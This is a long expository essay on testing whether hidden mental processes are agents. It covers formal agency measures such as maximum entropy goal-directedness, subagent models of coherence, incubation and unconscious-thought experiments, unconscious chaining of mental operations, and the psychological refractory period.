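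Their full procedure uses diagrams of cause and effect, but the core of it is simple. Let $m$ stand for the way the world turns actions into outcomes, and let $\pi(m)$ be the policy that the system settles on when the world works that way. The system is an agent if

$$\pi(m) \neq \pi(m') \quad \text{for some } m \text{ and } m',$$

and if this difference disappears once its actions no longer affect anything. The second condition excludes things that change for other reasons, as a battery does when it runs down faster in the cold.

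Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it meant to with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slides the wrong way with probability 0.75. Stepping right now gets the cheese with probability 0.3, and stepping left with probability 0.7. Before the change, a mouse that is after cheese behaves identically to one with a fixed habit of stepping right. After learning about the ice, only the mouse that is after cheese will start stepping left.

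The thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching it on in a cold room.

To test a hidden process this way, an experimenter would change what an action does without the person noticing. If the behaviour still adapted, conscious planning could not explain the adaptation. But the definition allows the system to learn about the change over many trials, and plain reinforcement can produce that learning without forecasting outcomes. So a system can pass the test without meeting Davoody Beni's stricter condition. Adapting on the first trial after the change would be much better evidence of planning.

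### Better than chance

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

A goal alone doesn't yield a prediction, because a system can be good or bad at pursuing it. So for each level of success that is possible, they take the most random way of choosing that achieves that level. Such a chooser builds in nothing except the goal and a degree of competence. The score uses whichever of these choosers predicts the system best:

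$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^*} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \Big[ \sum_D \Big( \log \pi^*(D \mid o_D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D} \Big) \Big]$$

Here $U$ is the goal, which assigns a number to each outcome, and $\pi$ is the way the system actually chooses. $D$ ranges over the system's decisions, $o_D$ is what it can observe when making decision $D$, and $n_D$ is the number of options it has. $\pi^*$ ranges over the most random ways of choosing, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over what the system actually does.

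Take a process that repeatedly picks between two options, of which exactly one serves the goal each time. It picks that one nine times in ten, so the chooser that predicts it best does the same. In base-2 logarithms, the prediction earns log 0.9 = −0.152 on nine occasions out of ten and log 0.1 = −3.322 on the tenth, which averages −0.469. Random guessing earns log ½ = −1. The score is the difference, about 0.53 bits. More generally, a process that serves the goal with probability $p$ scores

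$$1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of unpredictability. At five times in ten, $H$ is 1 and the score is zero. This agrees with MacDermott and colleagues' own example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese eight times in ten. They give it 0.19 and a perfect mouse 0.69, but in natural logarithms, and these convert to 0.28 bits and 1 bit.

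$H$ has to be the entropy of whether each choice serves the goal, which can differ from the entropy of the choices themselves. A mouse that always goes right is predictable, but if the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse scores zero for pursuing cheese. A process that serves the goal only one time in ten also scores 0.53 bits, because avoiding the goal that reliably is not accidental either. MacDermott and colleagues note that such systems could be given a negative score.

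A thermostat also scores well on MEG. Each time it checks the room, it can have the heating on or off, and a working thermostat always picks the one that brings the temperature closer to the setting. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system that always takes the uniquely best option gets the highest possible score, so the thermostat gets one bit per decision, nearly twice as much as the process that was right nine times in ten. It scores this high because MEG compares the goal only with random guessing, and not with a rule such as "on when cold", which would predict the thermostat just as well. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a process has a goal or only a function.

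MEG also does not reliably distinguish means from ends. If a decision affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. A coffee process would score at least as high for filling the cup as for getting caffeine into the blood, even if caffeine were its only goal.

Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of goal-directedness than reaching a hard one. MacDermott and colleagues had a simulated agent cross a windy grid beside a cliff, and widened its target from one square to three. The best policy's goal-directedness score for reaching the target fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because many more ways of behaving succeeded. People often credit hidden processes with goals as broad as "keeping me safe", which nearly any behaviour might serve.

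### Coherence and the money pump

Consistent choices can also be evidence of agency, even if no one has first guessed the goal. Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They are complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. With a finite list of options, anyone whose preferences are complete and transitive chooses as if they had given each option a number and always took the available option with the highest number. This assignment of numbers is a utility function. In the strictest sense, a system is coherent if it acts on a single utility function.

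The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea, cocoa to coffee and tea to cocoa. They have a cup of tea and pay a penny to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for cocoa, and a third to swap the cocoa for tea. They now have the tea they started with and three pence less, and a trader could repeat this until their money runs out.

Real people would probably notice after a round or two, and someone who saw the whole series coming might refuse the first swap. So the argument shows only that such preferences leave a person open to exploitation. Still, people sometimes lose money this way through their own choices, for example by paying for an app that locks their phone at eleven and then paying again at midnight to unlock it.

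### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth (2019) argues in *Why Subagents?* that a system can be impossible for a trader to exploit without having a single utility function. His example is a committee whose members each hold a veto.

Suppose two colleagues always have lunch together and switch to a different place only if neither objects. One cares only about distance and the other only about price. The café is close and expensive, while the canteen is far away and cheap. They stay at whichever one they are used to, because the first colleague vetoes leaving the café and the second vetoes leaving the canteen. A single utility function could explain this only by rating the two places equally. If the café then cuts its prices slightly and moves a little closer, it must rate higher than before, and therefore higher than the canteen, so a pair used to the canteen should switch to the café.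 But they stay, because the café is still more expensive and the second colleague objects. No single utility function over places to eat can produce these choices.

However, nobody can money-pump them. Every change they accept makes at least one of them better off and neither worse off, so no series of accepted changes can return them to where they started with less money.

Their caution leads them to turn down changes that would help one of them a lot and harm the other very little. In a later post written with David Lorell, *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth argued that members of such a committee would gain by making deals in advance, with each giving way in some situations in return for getting their way in others. After enough deals, the committee would act on one utility function after all. It would then look exactly like a single agent from outside, though it would still have its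 members.

Kaj Sotala (2019) gives a more psychological account in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*. Akrasia is acting against your own better judgement. Sotala counts people as coherent to the extent that they switch to a better strategy when they become aware of one. In his model, the mind is a collection of subagents with different goals. It switches only if the mind as a whole thinks the new behaviour is likely enough to be better, no influential subagent is strongly convinced that it is bad, and the person's life leaves enough slack to consider new behaviour at all. On this account, the person still on their phone at one in the morning may know that going to bed would be better, but stay up because one influential subagent expects something bad from it.

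Sotala's account shows that subagents could add up to a fairly sensible person, but not that the parts are subagents, since a set of associations that add up to an expected reward could meet the same conditions. A well-run firm, made up of people, and a good chess program, made up of arithmetic, can both be coherent, so the coherence of a whole is almost no evidence of whether its parts are agents.

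Getting stuck is more informative, though a habit or a general reluctance to switch can also cause it. A large enough benefit of any kind should overcome general reluctance. If a part of the person is vetoing the change, only benefits that address its particular objection should help. In the phone example, a more comfortable bed wouldn't get the person to sleep, but cancelling tomorrow's meeting would. Even this wouldn't show that the objecting part plans, because a bad feeling associated with the meeting would have the same effect.

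### Is the goal in the system or in the model of it?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system it is applied to.

Their best argument is about how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now, or only to stop another mouse from getting it. One can always add another detail, and the same run through the maze fits many of the resulting goals. But further experiments can narrow the list, for example by offering the mouse bread. Some vagueness will remain, as it does with people, who may queue at a café without knowing whether they want the caffeine or the break.

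Their counterexamples to MEG are less convincing. In one, the grid contains no cheese, and they say that a mouse wandering at random counts as seeking cheese because no other strategy would do better. But MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score is zero whenever a system's choices can't affect the goal, which seems right here. Adding a second mouse causes more trouble for MEG. Each mouse's best move then depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. Subagents in one head would presumably affect each other all the time, so this problem would arise in the very cases at issue.

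Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system helps. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a separate classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded. That seems too strong, because many different sets of weights can do the same job, and the classifier never saw what the networks did with an input. The experiment is better evidence that goals are hard to identify from raw weights.

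They still accept that the measures could be useful if researchers state their assumptions. That seems right, and it allows a good deal of objectivity. An observer chooses the goal, the decisions and the rival explanations. Once those are fixed, anyone will calculate the same score, such as 0.53 bits for a process that serves the goal nine times in ten.

### A condition on the mechanism

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject the idea that agency depends on the observer, because it could then no longer be an objective feature of a system. They also distrust behaviour as evidence, since very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They propose a condition on the mechanism that any agent has to meet, though meeting it isn't enough to make something an agent. The system's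 own activity must change the way it handles its inputs:

$$R_t = T_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)$$

At time $t$, the system receives an input $I_t$ and applies a rule $T_t$ to it. The result, plus some noise $\varepsilon_t$, is the response $R_t$. A second rule, $G$, then revises $T_t$ based on that response. Simple reflexes fail this test because they pass a signal on without transforming it. A system with a memory also fails if it always combines past and present inputs in the same way. Thermostats fail too, since Kagan and colleagues put some in the first group and some in the second.

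The condition is easy to meet. One of the paper's examples that meets it is a simulated electrical component that adjusts its sensitivity to its own recent activity, which has no more of a goal than an eye adapting to the dark. The condition is therefore mainly useful for ruling systems out, and it may rule out too much. A process that had learned to compare routes to a café and then stopped learning would fail because its rule is fixed, but it could still plan.

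The test's result also depends partly on how an observer describes the system. If we treat the changing rule $T_t$ as part of the system's memory, we are left with one fixed rule that takes an input and a memory and produces a response and a new memory. Under that description, the same component fails. Kagan and colleagues count recurrent neural networks among the systems that pass, but after training, such a network's weights are typically fixed and only its internal state changes. Whether it passes therefore depends on which of its parts we count as the rule.

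### Where to draw the boundary

The same difficulty affects all of these tests, because someone must define the system before any of them can give a result. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs. In the driver's case, a process that takes in landmarks and outputs turns looks like a device. If the system also includes the years in which the driver moved house and learned the new route, "wants to get home" becomes the better explanation.

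Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence. They hold that the thermostat is not an agent by itself, but the thermostat together with its designers is, because the designers would have built it differently if the heater had cooled the room and they had known it. For the same reason, they count the process that trains an AI system as part of an agent, while the finished system usually isn't one by itself. This neatly explains how functions relate to goals, but it defines agents broadly. Evolution would have produced a different pupil if light had different effects on the eye, so the pupil together with its evolution should count as an agent too.

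The number of agents can also depend on the level of detail in the description. Some learning systems have a critic, which predicts the reward from each possible action, and an actor, which picks the action the critic rates highest. Kenton and colleagues' method identifies two agents here, since the critic aims at accurate predictions and the actor at high ratings. When the variables that separate them are left out, the method identifies one agent aiming at reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate. The method also merges agents that share a goal, such as a person and a robot working for exactly the same outcome. Some of the disagreement between the serial and background views may similarly arise because the two sides describe the same brain at different levels of detail.

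With MEG, whoever does the measuring sets the boundary by deciding which choices and outcomes to include. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation can get a perfect score when the measured outcome is its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring how far a language model aims at the text it writes wouldn't be very informative. Leaving out the outcome a process is directed at makes the score too low.

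The greatest risk in testing a hidden process is drawing the boundary around the whole person, because the person's conscious choices would then raise the score. An experimenter has to separate the process from those choices before calculating anything, either by keeping information from the person's attention or by studying people in whom injury or surgery has cut the process off.

Combining two of the tests would help. MacDermott and colleagues suggest applying their measure after changing the system's surroundings, but have not tried it. If a cooler replaces the heater, a thermostat cools the room whenever it would have warmed it, and its score under the signed version of the measure drops from plus one bit to minus one. A mouse that relearns how to reach the cheese after its surroundings change recovers a positive score.

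## Solutions that come after work on a problem has stopped

When a person stops thinking about a problem, any hidden process still working on it is easier to separate from their conscious choices. The answer may turn up days later, in the middle of something else, at a time the person didn't choose. If something really was working on the problem in between, this is the clearest human example of asynchronous work.

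The French mathematician Henri Poincaré gave the best-known account of solutions arriving after work has stopped in the early twentieth century. Bayesian Spectacles' *Henri Poincaré*, a post on a psychology blog, reprints it at length. Poincaré had been studying a class of functions when he left his home in Caen for a geological excursion, and the journey made him forget his mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus, it occurred to him that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He went on with a conversation and verified the idea when he got home. Two more ideas came to him in the same way, one on a cliff walk and the other in the street during his military service.

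Poincaré called this suddenness "a manifest sign of long, unconscious prior work". He considered two accounts of the work. In the first, a "subliminal self" with judgement and tact does the work, and may even guess better than the conscious self. He admitted that he would hate to accept this. He preferred the second, in which the unconscious combines ideas blindly and in great numbers, and only combinations that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty become conscious. He noticed that his sudden ideas, when false, would nearly always have been elegant if true.

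There are far too many combinations of ideas to try blindly. Poincaré addressed this problem by picturing ideas as hooked atoms hanging on a wall. Days of apparently useless conscious effort take some of them down and set them moving, and they keep colliding after the person stops. Because the person chose those atoms with an aim in mind, a random collision among them has a reasonable chance of being useful. He added that unconscious work never produces the result of a long calculation, only a starting point for one.

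Poincaré preferred something close to the serial view, though he might seem to support the background view. On this account, the whole person consciously held the aim, while background processes combined ideas and filtered the results.

Poincaré's testimony is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, points out that Poincaré was describing events from nearly thirty years earlier, and that some equally famous stories, such as Kekulé discovering the structure of benzene in a dream, have turned out to be false. Even if Poincaré remembered the omnibus accurately, he could have forgotten a few moments of thought about the functions. He was also more likely to remember journeys on which an idea came to him than journeys without one.

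### Why a break might help

Psychologists call the time away from a problem incubation. In the usual experiment, one group works on a problem, does something else for a few minutes and then returns to it, while another group works for the same total time without a break. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, pooled such studies and found that breaks help. Gilhooly counts 117 studies in their analysis and gives the average benefit as 0.29 standard deviations, while *Don't Wait to Incubate* (Gilhooly, Georgiou and colleagues, 2012) gives 0.32 for the same analysis. At 0.29, a randomly chosen person who took a break would do better than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 58% of the time.

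The benefit was about twice as large, at 0.65, for tasks with many possible answers, such as thinking of unusual uses for a brick. *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) combined 195 results from 52 studies of creative tasks and found an average benefit of 0.39. The effect seems to be real but modest, and at least three things could cause it.

The first explanation is unconscious work. The problem may stay active in the person's mind while they do something else, so that new associations form around it. If so, a break should help even before the person starts working on the problem, provided they know what it is. A break spent on a similar task should help less, because that task and the unconscious work would need the same mental resources.

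A break could help people solve a problem because they forget a wrong approach, without any background work on the problem. They get stuck on that approach, and their memory of it fades during the break. If this is right, longer breaks should help more, and so should doing a similar task during the break, since it interferes with that memory. A break before starting should not help, because there is no wrong approach to forget yet. In one variant of this explanation, switching attention away is enough for a fresh start, and the length of the break makes no difference.

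People may instead keep going back to the problem. Someone who is supposed to be solving anagrams may think about the brick for a moment, which is ordinary conscious work. If this explains the benefit, people should do worse at the anagrams.

*The incubation effect of creative thinking* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists another possibility, that something nearby happens to provide a clue while the problem is still active in memory. If so, breaks of medium length should help most.

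There is good evidence that forgetting helps. In one experiment that Gilhooly reviews, people got word problems with misleading clues. After a break, those who had forgotten the clues were more likely to find the solutions, and longer breaks made forgetting more likely. In another experiment, which used a geometry puzzle, breaks helped whether they lasted four minutes or twelve, and whether people did a crossword or leafed through a newspaper. That fits the variant about switching attention. So some of the benefit of breaks probably involves no hidden work on the problem.

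But forgetting can't explain a benefit from a break taken before work starts, so Gilhooly and colleagues designed their 2012 experiment to test such a break. They asked 184 students for new uses for a brick. Some worked for seven minutes without a break. Others heard the instructions, spent four minutes on anagrams or on mentally rotating shapes, and then started their seven minutes. The rest took the same kind of break after five minutes of work. Both breaks increased the number of uses, including the number that students marked as having first occurred to them during the task, but the break before starting helped more.

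The comparison group also did anagrams and rotations, but in random order, so some did them before the brick task, presumably without knowing it was coming. The order made no significant difference to their scores. This suggests that people did better because they knew about the brick task during the break, not because the anagrams had warmed them up, although the groups were too small for the comparison to be decisive.

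Gilhooly and colleagues checked for conscious returns by comparing how well students did the anagrams and rotations during a break with how well they did them as their only task. They found no sign that performance was worse during the break, and Gilhooly thinks it is safe to rule this explanation out. That is too confident, because the measure is too coarse to detect several stray thoughts. The students attempted roughly seven to nine rotations in four minutes, or about one every half a minute, and thinking of a doorstop takes only a second.

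Other results are stronger evidence against the idea that breaks help because people consciously return to the problem. Benjamin Baird and colleagues monitored people's thoughts during a break and found that how often they thought about the problem was unrelated to how well they did afterwards. Sio and Ormerod found that for verbal puzzles, an easy task during the break helped more than rest, even though rest gives people the best opportunity to think about the problem.

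Evidence for the prediction about similar tasks is mixed. In the 2012 experiment, anagrams and rotations helped equally. A year later, the same group reported the predicted pattern, with rotations helping more on a verbal task and anagrams on a spatial one. However, Ding, Yang and colleagues describe unconscious thought as independent of working memory, which holds the information a person is currently thinking with. If they are right, there is less reason to expect similar tasks to compete with unconscious thought. Until supporters of unconscious work agree on what it needs, neither result is very strong evidence against it.

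### Choosing a car while distracted

Thinking of uses for a brick may take little more than association. Choosing between options that each have many good and bad features is closer to deliberation, so a hidden process that did this well would be better evidence for the background view.

In a 2006 study, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues gave students up to twelve facts about each of four cars. Half the students then thought about their choice for four minutes, while the others solved anagrams. About 60 per cent of the distracted students picked the best car, compared with 22 per cent of those who had thought about their choice. Dijksterhuis and Loran Nordgren proposed that unconscious thought can handle far more information than conscious thought, and that distraction gives it time to work.

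The second figure should have raised suspicion, because people guessing at random would have picked the best car 25 per cent of the time. It would be odd if people who thought for four minutes did no better than that.

Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues explain in *On making the right choice* (2015) why experiments like this can easily mislead. Each person chooses only once, and the result depends on their memory, concentration and knowledge of cars. Random assignment evens out these differences in large groups but often not in small ones. A 2008 review of 17 experiments had already found that only five showed a significant advantage for distraction, and that these five had the largest effects and the smallest samples.

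Supporters of the theory replied with their own meta-analysis in 2011, which found a small average advantage of about 0.22 standard deviations. They argued that the effect was real but needed the right conditions. For example, it was larger when people had been told they would have to make a choice, and when the distraction was a word-search puzzle instead of anagrams.

Nieuwenstein and colleagues designed an experiment to meet those conditions. Each of 399 students chose once between cars and once between apartments. They made one choice after deliberating and the other after three minutes of word-search puzzles, so the two conditions could be compared within each student. The best option had nine good features out of twelve and the worst had three. Half the students could deliberate for as long as they liked. In earlier experiments people had needed only about 30 seconds, and making them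 continue for several minutes might have worsened their choices.

The students showed no advantage for distraction. Nieuwenstein and colleagues also pooled the earlier studies and found that only those with small samples had reported an advantage. They conclude that there is no reliable support for the claim that distraction leads to better decisions than deliberation. The large experiment and the pattern in the older results make that conclusion hard to dispute.

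Even if distracted people had chosen as well as those who deliberated, that would not have shown that they were thinking unconsciously. They could have formed an impression of each car while reading about it, then remembered after the puzzle which one they liked. Only a clear advantage for distraction would have implied that something happened during the puzzle to improve their choices.

### Undirected thought in the service of a plan

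Mind wandering can also produce a solution that the person wasn't looking for. Someone in the shower drifts from a song to a holiday to the flat they are about to move into, and realises that the sofa won't fit up the stairs. They are conscious of these thoughts and could report them, so this isn't strictly background computation. But they didn't decide to think about the sofa, and the thought gives them information they need for the move.

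In *The myth of cognitive agency*, Metzinger (2013) estimates that people lack control over their own thinking for about two thirds of their conscious lives. He counts mind-wandering, his main example of mental behaviour, as subpersonal. People regain control when they notice their mind has wandered, but he suspects that this noticing is sometimes automatic too, and that people only describe it afterwards as something they did.

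In *How We Think*, Junker (2025) thinks that this picture makes mind-wandering too passive. He argues that it lets people explore other goals and ways of acting, at the risk of unsettling the intentions that long-term plans depend on. A trainee nurse who spends every afternoon imagining a different career might discover a better one, but might also never qualify. He also argues that mechanisms in the mind monitor, evaluate and regulate these thoughts, and concludes that mind-wandering is an actively guided form of learning.

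Such mechanisms would show that wandering thoughts are under some control, but the size of the eye's pupil is also controlled, and the person doesn't guide it. Junker would still need to show that the guidance of wandering thoughts belongs to the person, or that it comes from the plan the thoughts end up advancing.

Thoughts can serve a plan without being guided by it. Last week's papers on a desk may remind someone to pay a bill, even if nobody left them there as a reminder. Recent concerns could similarly leave memories active, so that they often come to mind when a person's attention wanders. To show that a plan was guiding these wandering thoughts, one would have to find that they turn to whatever the plan requires next, even when the person has recently been thinking or worrying about something else.

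### A goal, or memories that are still active

The same contrast applies to incubation. John Kounios and Mark Beeman illustrate the strongest version of unconscious work with a man whose job is to solve long anagrams. He searches systematically all day and goes home without an answer. A night-shift worker picks up where he left off and later phones him with the solution. If the unconscious works this way, it has the same goal and methods as the conscious person. Gilhooly rejects this idea because a systematic search requires holding intermediate results in mind, which on the standard view makes those results conscious.

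The experiments can also be explained without unconscious work on the problem. In one of them, people saw three words, such as *cottage*, *blue* and *mouse*, and had to find a fourth that goes with all of them, here *cheese*. A break immediately after seeing the words did not help people solve more of these puzzles. But for puzzles they had failed to solve, a word recognition test suggested that the break had made the solution more active in their memory. Since each of the three words is linked to *cheese*, activation spreading from all three would add up there without any process directed at finding an answer.

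In another experiment, people listed uses for a piece of paper and did not expect to return to the task, but they still benefited from a break. If they believed the task was over, they had no reason to keep pursuing it. The simplest explanation is that the relevant memories stayed active for a while by themselves.

In sleep studies, researchers reactivate memories more directly. Sanders and colleagues (2019) paired each puzzle in a set with a different sound. While participants slept, the experimenters played the sounds for some of the puzzles each participant had failed to solve that evening. In the morning, participants solved more of these puzzles than of the other unsolved ones. This is good evidence that reactivating a problem during sleep can help people solve it. But the experimenters chose which problems to reactivate, so the result doesn't show that a sleeping brain selects problems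 to work on. The sounds may also have improved participants' memory of the puzzles, giving them a better starting point when they woke up.

Gilhooly makes the best case that a goal is involved. He suggests that when someone sets a problem aside, a representation of the goal stays active below the threshold of consciousness and sends activation towards associations relevant to a solution. When a good association becomes active, it and the goal strengthen each other until both become conscious. This would explain how the right idea gets selected without Poincaré's special sense of beauty, and why it seems to arrive suddenly.

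A process like this would represent an outcome, so it would do more than replay memories, but it would still be a very limited agent. As Gilhooly describes it, the goal representation can bring about what it represents only by spreading activation until there is a match, much as a thermostat can only use its heater. It doesn't compare routes to a solution or choose another method when the first one fails.

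The brick experiment is the best evidence here for anything like this, because its benefit depended on people knowing the task before the break. But hearing the word *brick* might have activated useful memories even without an active goal. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could mention a brick to two groups before the break but tell only one of them that they would have to find uses for it. If only that group benefited, the goal would have made a difference. Evidence of planning would require the hidden process to find a way around a new obstacle during the break, and none of these experiments presented one.

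## Chains of reasoning without awareness

To get around a new obstacle, a hidden process would have to take at least two steps and use the result of one in the next. If the usual café is shut, for example, it would have to think of other cafés nearby and then work out which is open. The serial view assumes that only the workspace can pass a result from one step to the next. Psychologists have tested this on a very small scale by asking people to do sums with numbers they don't know they have seen.

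### Two operations on an unseen digit

Sackur and Dehaene (2009), in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, asked people to add two to a digit, or subtract two from it, and then say whether the result was larger or smaller than five. In one of their four experiments, they masked the digit by flashing it briefly next to other shapes so that people didn't consciously see it, but people still had to answer.

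*Les limites du traitement subliminal* (Dehaene, 2009) describes four tasks in which people had to name a digit (2, 4, 6 or 8), add two to it, compare it with five, or add two and then compare the result with five. They did better than chance at each of the three single operations, even though they hadn't seen the digit, but were at chance when they had to add and then compare.

For most of the digits, someone could get the chained task right without doing the addition. Both 2 and 2 + 2 are smaller than five, while 6 and 8 are larger than five with or without the extra two. Only the 4 is informative, because 4 is smaller than five but 4 + 2 is larger. When people subtract two instead, only the 6 is informative. Dehaene therefore plots the trials on which the answers with and without the arithmetic conflict. If the unseen digit had gone straight to the comparison, people would have been wrong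 on most of these trials, and if both steps had run in order, they would have been right on most of them. People were neither mostly wrong nor mostly right.

Weak individual steps, rather than a missing workspace, could explain the failure. Suppose that each step is right 60% of the time when the digit is unseen, and that two errors cancel out. The chain is then right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). An experimenter needs about 200 answers to have a good chance of telling 60% from guessing, but about 4,900 for 52%. So a chain of two weak steps can look like guessing even if nothing prevents the steps from connecting.

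Dehaene suggests that the workspace accumulates information until it is precise enough, as well as broadcasting it. He quotes a warning that early errors get amplified in long calculations. On this account, an unseen digit fails to support a chain of reasoning because nothing cleans up the intermediate result. That seems plausible, but it leaves open whether a process that starts with clean input would need the workspace at all.

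Even when people can see the digit, they don't carry out the steps in strict order. Sackur and Dehaene found that the comparison starts before the addition has finished, and at first uses the original digit. Someone adding two to 4 would briefly lean towards "smaller" before settling on "larger". Fan, Singh and colleagues (2011), in *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations*, compared chained tasks with independent ones performed one after the other, and found that chaining takes extra time. So getting the right number into the second step seems to require processing of its own.

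Computer models show one way to chain operations. *A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations* (Chateau-Laurent, Eliasmith and Thill, 2020) describes a simulation with spiking neurons in which only information that enters the workspace can last and travel to whichever processor needs it next. The model can perform three different chains. *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information* (Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen, 2025) applies the same idea to artificial networks. These models are evidence that a workspace is enough for chaining, but not that it is necessary, because their designers chose to send the results through one.

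### Chains that people have practised

The brain can combine some information without awareness. van Gaal, Naccache and colleagues (2014), in *Can the meaning of multiple words be integrated unconsciously?*, tested whether people can apply a negation to a word when they see neither. The brain responds differently to a word whose meaning clashes with what came before, as in "happy war". Dehaene (2026), in *Profondeur et limites du traitement non-conscient*, reports that an unseen "not" or "very" before the adjective changes this response, so the brain must have combined the unseen words to some extent.

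He also describes an experiment in which people judged whether four visible digits added up to more than 20. Four unseen digits shown beforehand also influenced their answers. This is a kind of arithmetic, but people could be doing it by forming a running impression of how large the numbers are, with no intermediate result to pass on.

The combinations also span only short distances. In another experiment, an unseen sentence affected the brain's response to its visible final verb only if at most one word separated the verb from its subject. When people could see the sentence, the distance made no difference.

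Dehaene's general view is that almost any automatised chain of processors can run without consciousness. This important qualification makes novelty the key factor. English speakers have put "not" in front of adjectives since early childhood, but hardly anyone has practised adding two and comparing with five. A process steering someone to an unfamiliar café would need a new combination of steps, which favours the serial view, while a familiar routine such as the drive home gives that view less support.

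A planner also has to notice when a step has gone wrong. After people press the wrong button, their brains usually produce a characteristic signal within about a tenth of a second. Dehaene reports that this signal appears only if they consciously saw what they were responding to. If they didn't, they can still guess better than chance whether they made a mistake. He thinks the signal comes from comparing the response with a conscious intention, while the guess needs only a rough estimate of confidence. A hidden planner would also need something to compare its results with, because a vague sense that things are going badly wouldn't tell it which step to change.

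### Queueing for a decision

The brain also seems to handle responses one at a time, even when people can see everything clearly. If someone has to respond to two things in quick succession, the second response is delayed. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

The usual explanation divides each task into perception, decision and movement. Perception and movement in one task can overlap with any stage of the other, but only one decision can run at a time. Suppose perception takes 150 milliseconds, the decision 300 and the movement 150. A task done alone then takes 600 milliseconds. In the table, the first stimulus appears at zero, so its decision runs from 150 to 450 milliseconds.

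| Gap before the second stimulus | Perception of it ends at | Decision about it starts at | Second response at | Reaction time for second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 150 ms | 450 ms | 900 ms | 900 ms |
| 100 ms | 250 ms | 450 ms | 900 ms | 800 ms |
| 300 ms | 450 ms | 450 ms | 900 ms | 600 ms |
| 900 ms | 1,050 ms | 1,050 ms | 1,500 ms | 600 ms |

With no gap between the two stimuli, the brain perceives the second after 150 milliseconds but can't start deciding about it for another 300. Each extra millisecond between the stimuli shortens that wait by a millisecond, until there is no wait. Real delays are also in the hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026).

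Brain recordings support the idea that only the middle stage waits. *La temporalité du traitement conscient* (Dehaene, 2026) describes an experiment in which people used their right hand to respond to a number comparison task and their left to judge the pitch of a tone. The tone came 0, 300, 900 or 1,200 milliseconds after the number. The early brain response always followed the tone by the same interval. The late response to the tone, which Dehaene links to the workspace, was much delayed when the two tasks were close together. The responses to the number stayed the same.

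People don't notice the delay in the second task, and they leave it out when they estimate how long that task took them. They believe that the second stimulus appeared around the time they finished the first task or later. So their impression of having handled the two tasks in an orderly way is little evidence of when their brain began working on each.

Practice can greatly shorten the delay in doing a second task. Mark Van Selst, Eric Ruthruff and James Johnston reported in 1999 that the delay fell from about 350 milliseconds to about 40 after 36 sessions. In 2001, Eric Schumacher and colleagues found that after about five sessions, some people could do two simple tasks together almost as fast as either one alone.

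Practised tasks may stop needing the shared stage, or practice may just shorten the decisions. If the decision in the table took 50 milliseconds instead of 300, the longest possible wait would be 50 milliseconds, and a slight difference in when the two decisions started would hide even that. Paul Dux and colleagues scanned people before and after two weeks of training, and concluded in 2009 that the training had sped up processing in the prefrontal cortex rather than moved the work elsewhere. That favours shorter decisions, though one study of a few people can't rule out that some tasks eventually stop using the shared stage.

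Both readings make it hard to infer "one plan at a time" directly from the refractory period. If practised tasks bypass the queue, the brain can pursue two familiar goals at once. If they don't, the queue still clears in under a second, so two planners with week-long plans could take turns at the shared stage hundreds of times during a bus ride. The serial view therefore also depends on the claim that the same planner always uses the stage.

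A stimulus may not occupy the conscious workspace for as long as someone is looking at it. *Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period*, a recent preprint, uses the delay that one task imposes on the next to work out when conscious access occurs. In research of this kind, the delay did not depend on how long a stimulus stayed in view, which suggests that the stimulus occupies the workspace briefly and then leaves room for something else.

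Practice also changes how people do a task. At first, they have to remember that a high tone means the left button. After thousands of trials, the tone probably prompts the left press automatically, without people modelling what would happen if they pressed the right button. Doing two such tasks at once isn't the same as having two plans. To test for two plans, an experimenter would have to change the rules of one task while the other kept the workspace busy, and see whether people adapted.

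### Subtraction that nobody saw

Ran Hassin and his colleagues claimed in 2012 that people can solve multistep sums without awareness. They hid the sums with the technique Jiang and colleagues had used to hide nude images. This technique can keep something out of awareness for up to two seconds, far longer than a masked digit lasts.

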